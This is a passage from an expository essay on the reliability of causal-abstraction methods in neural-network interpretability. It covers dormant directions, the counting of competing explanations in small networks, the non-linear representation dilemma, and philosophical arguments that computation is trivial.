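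*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to learn such conversions. The method starts with an arbitrary conversion and adjusts it until swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case that needed such a conversion. It involves a task psychologists use to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both pairs. The answer is "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of stars, and also for two mismatched pairs. Chimpanzees and young children can learn this task. Neural networks can too, and they can apply it to new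 objects, which some researchers had argued they could not do. The natural algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in any group of units of a trained network, but they found them after a conversion of this kind.

The search makes the mapping much more flexible, but it also changes how to interpret a high score. In the example of the three digits, researchers choose a site and then test the prediction, whereas distributed alignment search looks for a conversion that makes the prediction come true. Researchers therefore measure the score on pairs of inputs left out of the search, as they do with probes, but this does not rule out every false match.

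### Directions that the network does not use

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a search can find a direction that controls a network's output even though the network does not normally use it. Suppose a network that chooses a name has two units. The first is 4 when the repeated name comes first in the sentence and −4 when it comes second, but it doesn't affect any later part of the network. The second does affect later parts, but it stays at 0 for all such sentences. Copying both values from a run of the first kind into one of the second would change (−4, 0) to (4, 0), with no effect on the answer.

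If the search picks the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), swapping only the component along that direction adds 4 to both units, so (−4, 0) becomes (0, 4). This changes the answer by setting the second unit to 4, a value it has never had in this task. The diagonal direction only seems to hold the position of the name, because it combines the first unit, which carries that information but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but doesn't carry the information. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

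Interchange interventions can produce unnatural states, even though they are meant to avoid them. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set variables to values the network actually produces. The swap above obeys this rule, since the value along the diagonal comes from a real run, but it creates the combination (0, 4), which never occurs in a real run. Checking the size of the change would not reveal the problem, because a swap along one direction never moves the activations further than a swap of the whole state would, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out.

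Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They searched a layer of ordinary units that contributes almost nothing to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described. Swapping along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, whereas swapping the entire layer raised it by 8 per cent. They expect similar directions in every layer of ordinary units that lies between two parts of a network that pass information to each other.

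Researchers can change a model's answer about, say, where a landmark is by editing the weights of one layer, and the edit often works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues also show that such an edit has nearly the same effect as a swap along a single direction, so it too could work through a dormant direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

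They do not reject the method. In the same task, they found another direction that held the position of the name, in the activations that one layer passes to the next, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the parts of the network that write and read it. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that swapping this direction also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state it belongs to, so an effect of that size does not distinguish the two cases.

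Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that directions like these can still be meaningful, partly because a researcher can use them to predict and control the model's output. That may be enough for a company that wants to change an answer, even if the direction was dormant, but not for a researcher who wants to know how the network arrives at its answer on ordinary inputs, because the diagonal direction plays no part in that.

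### Counting the explanations of a small network

Makelov and colleagues worked on a model that nobody fully understands. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead chose networks so small that they could list nearly every possible explanation. They wanted to know whether the usual standards of interpretability research rule out all but one explanation, a property called identifiability.

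Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They examined it in both of the ways that interpretability researchers use. One is to look for a circuit and then interpret it, and the other is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits by removing parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate. A unit can often be read as more than one gate, depending on the cutoff between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "or" if any activation above 0.5 counts as a 1, but "and" if only activations above 1.5 count. They kept only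 the readings that were consistent from layer to layer, which still left an average of about 536 for each circuit, or 45,543 in all.

For the opposite approach, they listed 56 formulas for "exclusive or" that a network of this depth could follow, and tested two of them with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each formula.

They repeated the work with networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. The median number of explanations rose steeply with size:

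| Units in each hidden layer | Circuits with a consistent reading | Mappings with a perfect interchange score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had only a single circuit with a single interpretation. The figures for circuits are underestimates, because the researchers could not examine the largest circuits in the bigger networks.

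These numbers are a smaller problem for testing a functional theory than they seem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but where an algorithm runs is not part of a functional theory. Many of the 85 circuits might also fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied in GPT-2, since a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself to be counted. And two algorithms that both match a network perfectly may each be a correct partial description, as with p, q and r.

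The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss. They included different algorithms, and all passed the interchange test, the strictest test that many interpretability studies use. Preferring the simplest explanation did not reduce the list to one, and an explanation does not seem false just because it involves one more unit than another.

Larger networks might have fewer explanations if they have to use their units efficiently. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained networks to compute several gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but showed no clear change after that. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. These results don't show how many explanations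 a language model has, because language models train on vastly more varied data than these networks did.

### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple mappings, which assign ranges of a unit's activation to 0 or 1. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if mappings can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task.

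A network that has memorised its answers shows how this can happen. Suppose it assigns a code number to each of the 1,000 possible inputs of three digits, then looks up the total for that code. It never adds two digits. But a researcher can make a table listing the sum of the first two digits for every code. To replace this sum in the base input (1, 2, 3) with 9, the researcher uses the table to find a code for an input whose first two digits add up to 9 and whose third is 3, such as (4, 5, 3). The network looks up the code and outputs 12, as the first algorithm would. With another table, the researcher could swap in the code for (1, 5, 7) and get 13, as the second algorithm would. The network seems to follow both algorithms because the researcher's tables supply the sums.

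The theorem requires the network to give different activations to different inputs at every layer, as the memorising network does with its codes. For each possible output, every layer must also have some activations that would lead to it. The network has to be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it has to perform the task correctly. The possible inputs must be countable, which is true of texts of finite length. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. They also prove that, ignoring the rounding of numbers in a computer, an untrained transformer almost certainly gives different activations to different inputs.

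Proving that a mapping exists does not mean anyone can find it, so they tried to find one. They compared mappings that use the units as they are, linear mappings like the formulas for u and v, and nonlinear mappings computed by a second neural network that can run in both directions.

On the task with two pairs of objects, linear mappings scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear mappings scored close to perfect in all layers. A researcher who used only linear mappings might conclude that the network had finished comparing the objects within each pair by the third layer, but the nonlinear scores don't support that conclusion. The most complex mappings scored above 80 per cent even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

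A more realistic test used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned to output the correct name. Yet nonlinear mappings matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with perfect scores. The two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

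These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task. An untrained model still produces distinct activations for every sentence, and the search for a mapping can learn the task from them. Hewitt and Liang's large probe learned random labels in much the same way. Intervening on the network instead of only reading its activations does not prevent the mapping from learning the task itself.

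The one exception was an algorithm for the task with the objects, which copies the first object unchanged and works out the answer in a single further step. Its score stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing, whichever mapping the researchers tried. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists in a network that meets its conditions, so they suspected that their second network was not powerful enough to find it.

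### Rocks that compute

Philosophers debated a similar problem long before anyone could patch a language model. On a simple view of computation, a physical system runs a program if someone can pair the system's states with the program's states so that the paired states occur in the same order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this view makes computation trivial, because nearly anything would then run nearly any program.

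Suppose a rock warms in the sun from 20 to 21 and then to 22 degrees. We can label its state at 20 degrees "the digits are 1, 2 and 3", its state at 21 "the first sum is 3" and its state at 22 "the total is 6". Under these labels, the rock passes through the steps of an addition. This argument is the reverse of multiple realizability, because it matches one structure to many functions.

David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). A finite-state automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states by rules. Chalmers argued that, besides matching the program's sequence of states, a physical system must have a separate part for each component of the program's state, and these parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails because it has no separate part that holds the first sum, so nobody can set that sum to 9 and watch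 the rock go on to a state that represents 12.

An interchange intervention checks for this, and Geiger and colleagues regard causal abstraction as a more precise version of what Chalmers wanted. They therefore take the result by Sutter and colleagues seriously, as an even stronger argument for triviality than Putnam's. The memorising network produces 12 when a researcher sets the first sum to 9, so it formally meets Chalmers's demand, provided that the researcher may use a table of any complexity to define "the part that holds the first sum".

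The new argument is also narrower than Putnam's, which would let a rock run a chess program. Its theorem applies only if the algorithm and the network give the same answers, so a network that adds cannot match an algorithm that multiplies. The theorem still makes the choice between algorithms for the same task trivial, and this is the choice psychologists most wanted internal measurements to help with.

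### Limiting the mapping

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which argues that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, looks for the algorithm's variables this way. The reason for the restriction is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. A later layer can therefore easily use a variable that a weighted sum recovers, but would have little use for one that only a complicated table can recover.

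The largest Pythia model began to master the task after about 3,000 steps of training. The most complex nonlinear mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. A high score with this mapping is therefore about as likely whether or not the model can do the task, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Linear mappings came near a perfect score only once training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. A high score under the linear restriction is therefore much better evidence that the model has learned something like the algorithm.

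Sutter and colleagues said they could not formally justify concluding that the model stores the variable linearly, though they were tempted to. The linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping, too, had learned part of the task. Researchers can measure how much it learned by using an untrained network or a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already used such controls with causal abstraction in 2024.

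The restriction to linear mappings is also an assumption about how networks store information, and it may be false. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, but most studies of these models look for linear variables, so it is not surprising that they find linear ones. Researchers have found variables stored nonlinearly in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction indicates the symbol and its length indicates the position in the sequence, so several symbols can share the same units. A researcher who tried only linear mappings would wrongly reject an algorithm that these networks do follow.

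### Testing the match on new inputs

A second response is to require that a mapping work on inputs unlike those used to find it. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues searched for a mapping using one set of names and tested it on another, and the score was low. The same kind of mapping had earlier done very well on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual test on held-out data would have missed this failure. The memorising network would fail for the same reason, because a table drawn up for some of its codes contains nothing about the rest.

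Geiger and colleagues base their answer to the triviality argument on this point. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that matches it under some mapping, but they deny that every such match explains anything. People want explanations so that they can predict how a system will handle untried inputs, or what it will do after further training.

Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are related in the same way as two facial expressions. If she does this by comparing within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the experimenters should conclude that she was using a narrower method. Jing Huang and colleagues tested a similar prediction in a language model in 2025. A model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers should apply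 the same steps to Canadian dollars and to Turkish lira. Variables that the researchers had located with linear mappings helped predict when the model would get such variants right, including cases where other methods predicted wrongly.

This demand also gives a reason not to choose whichever algorithm scores highest. Suppose a network compares faces correctly, except that it treats two different faces as the same. An algorithm with that exception written into it would match the network perfectly. An algorithm without the exception would score slightly lower, but it would let us say that the network made a mistake about those two faces, and it may better predict the network's behaviour with new faces. Geiger and colleagues think we can say that a network represents something only if we can also say that it sometimes misrepresents it.

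Testing whether mappings generalise to new inputs cannot distinguish every pair of algorithms. The network with units p, q and r would match both orders of addition for any digits, because the mappings are simple formulas that hold for every input. Inputs can also be new to different degrees. A mapping that still works when the names change may fail on longer sentences, so researchers have to decide before they see the scores which changes the algorithm should withstand.

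### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, which refer to different quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever suits the problem. An engineer who wants to control a network could likewise judge an explanation by whether it helps predict and control the output.

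That attitude works well for p, q and r, where each algorithm is true of the network and a third one shows how they fit together, but it works badly for the memorising network. Both orders of addition match that network only by using tables that contain the answers, and a researcher who accepted them would wrongly expect the network to add numbers it had never seen. If a psychologist has two rival theories and accepts both, the measurement has not shown which is right.

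Researchers who want a single explanation can require more than a high interchange score. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which the simplest circuits for "exclusive or" did not have to do. They also point to a framework that Vilas and colleagues took from neuroscience, in which an explanation must pass several kinds of test. Each added test should remove some candidates, but nobody has yet shown that any set of tests would leave only one, even in a network with six hidden units.
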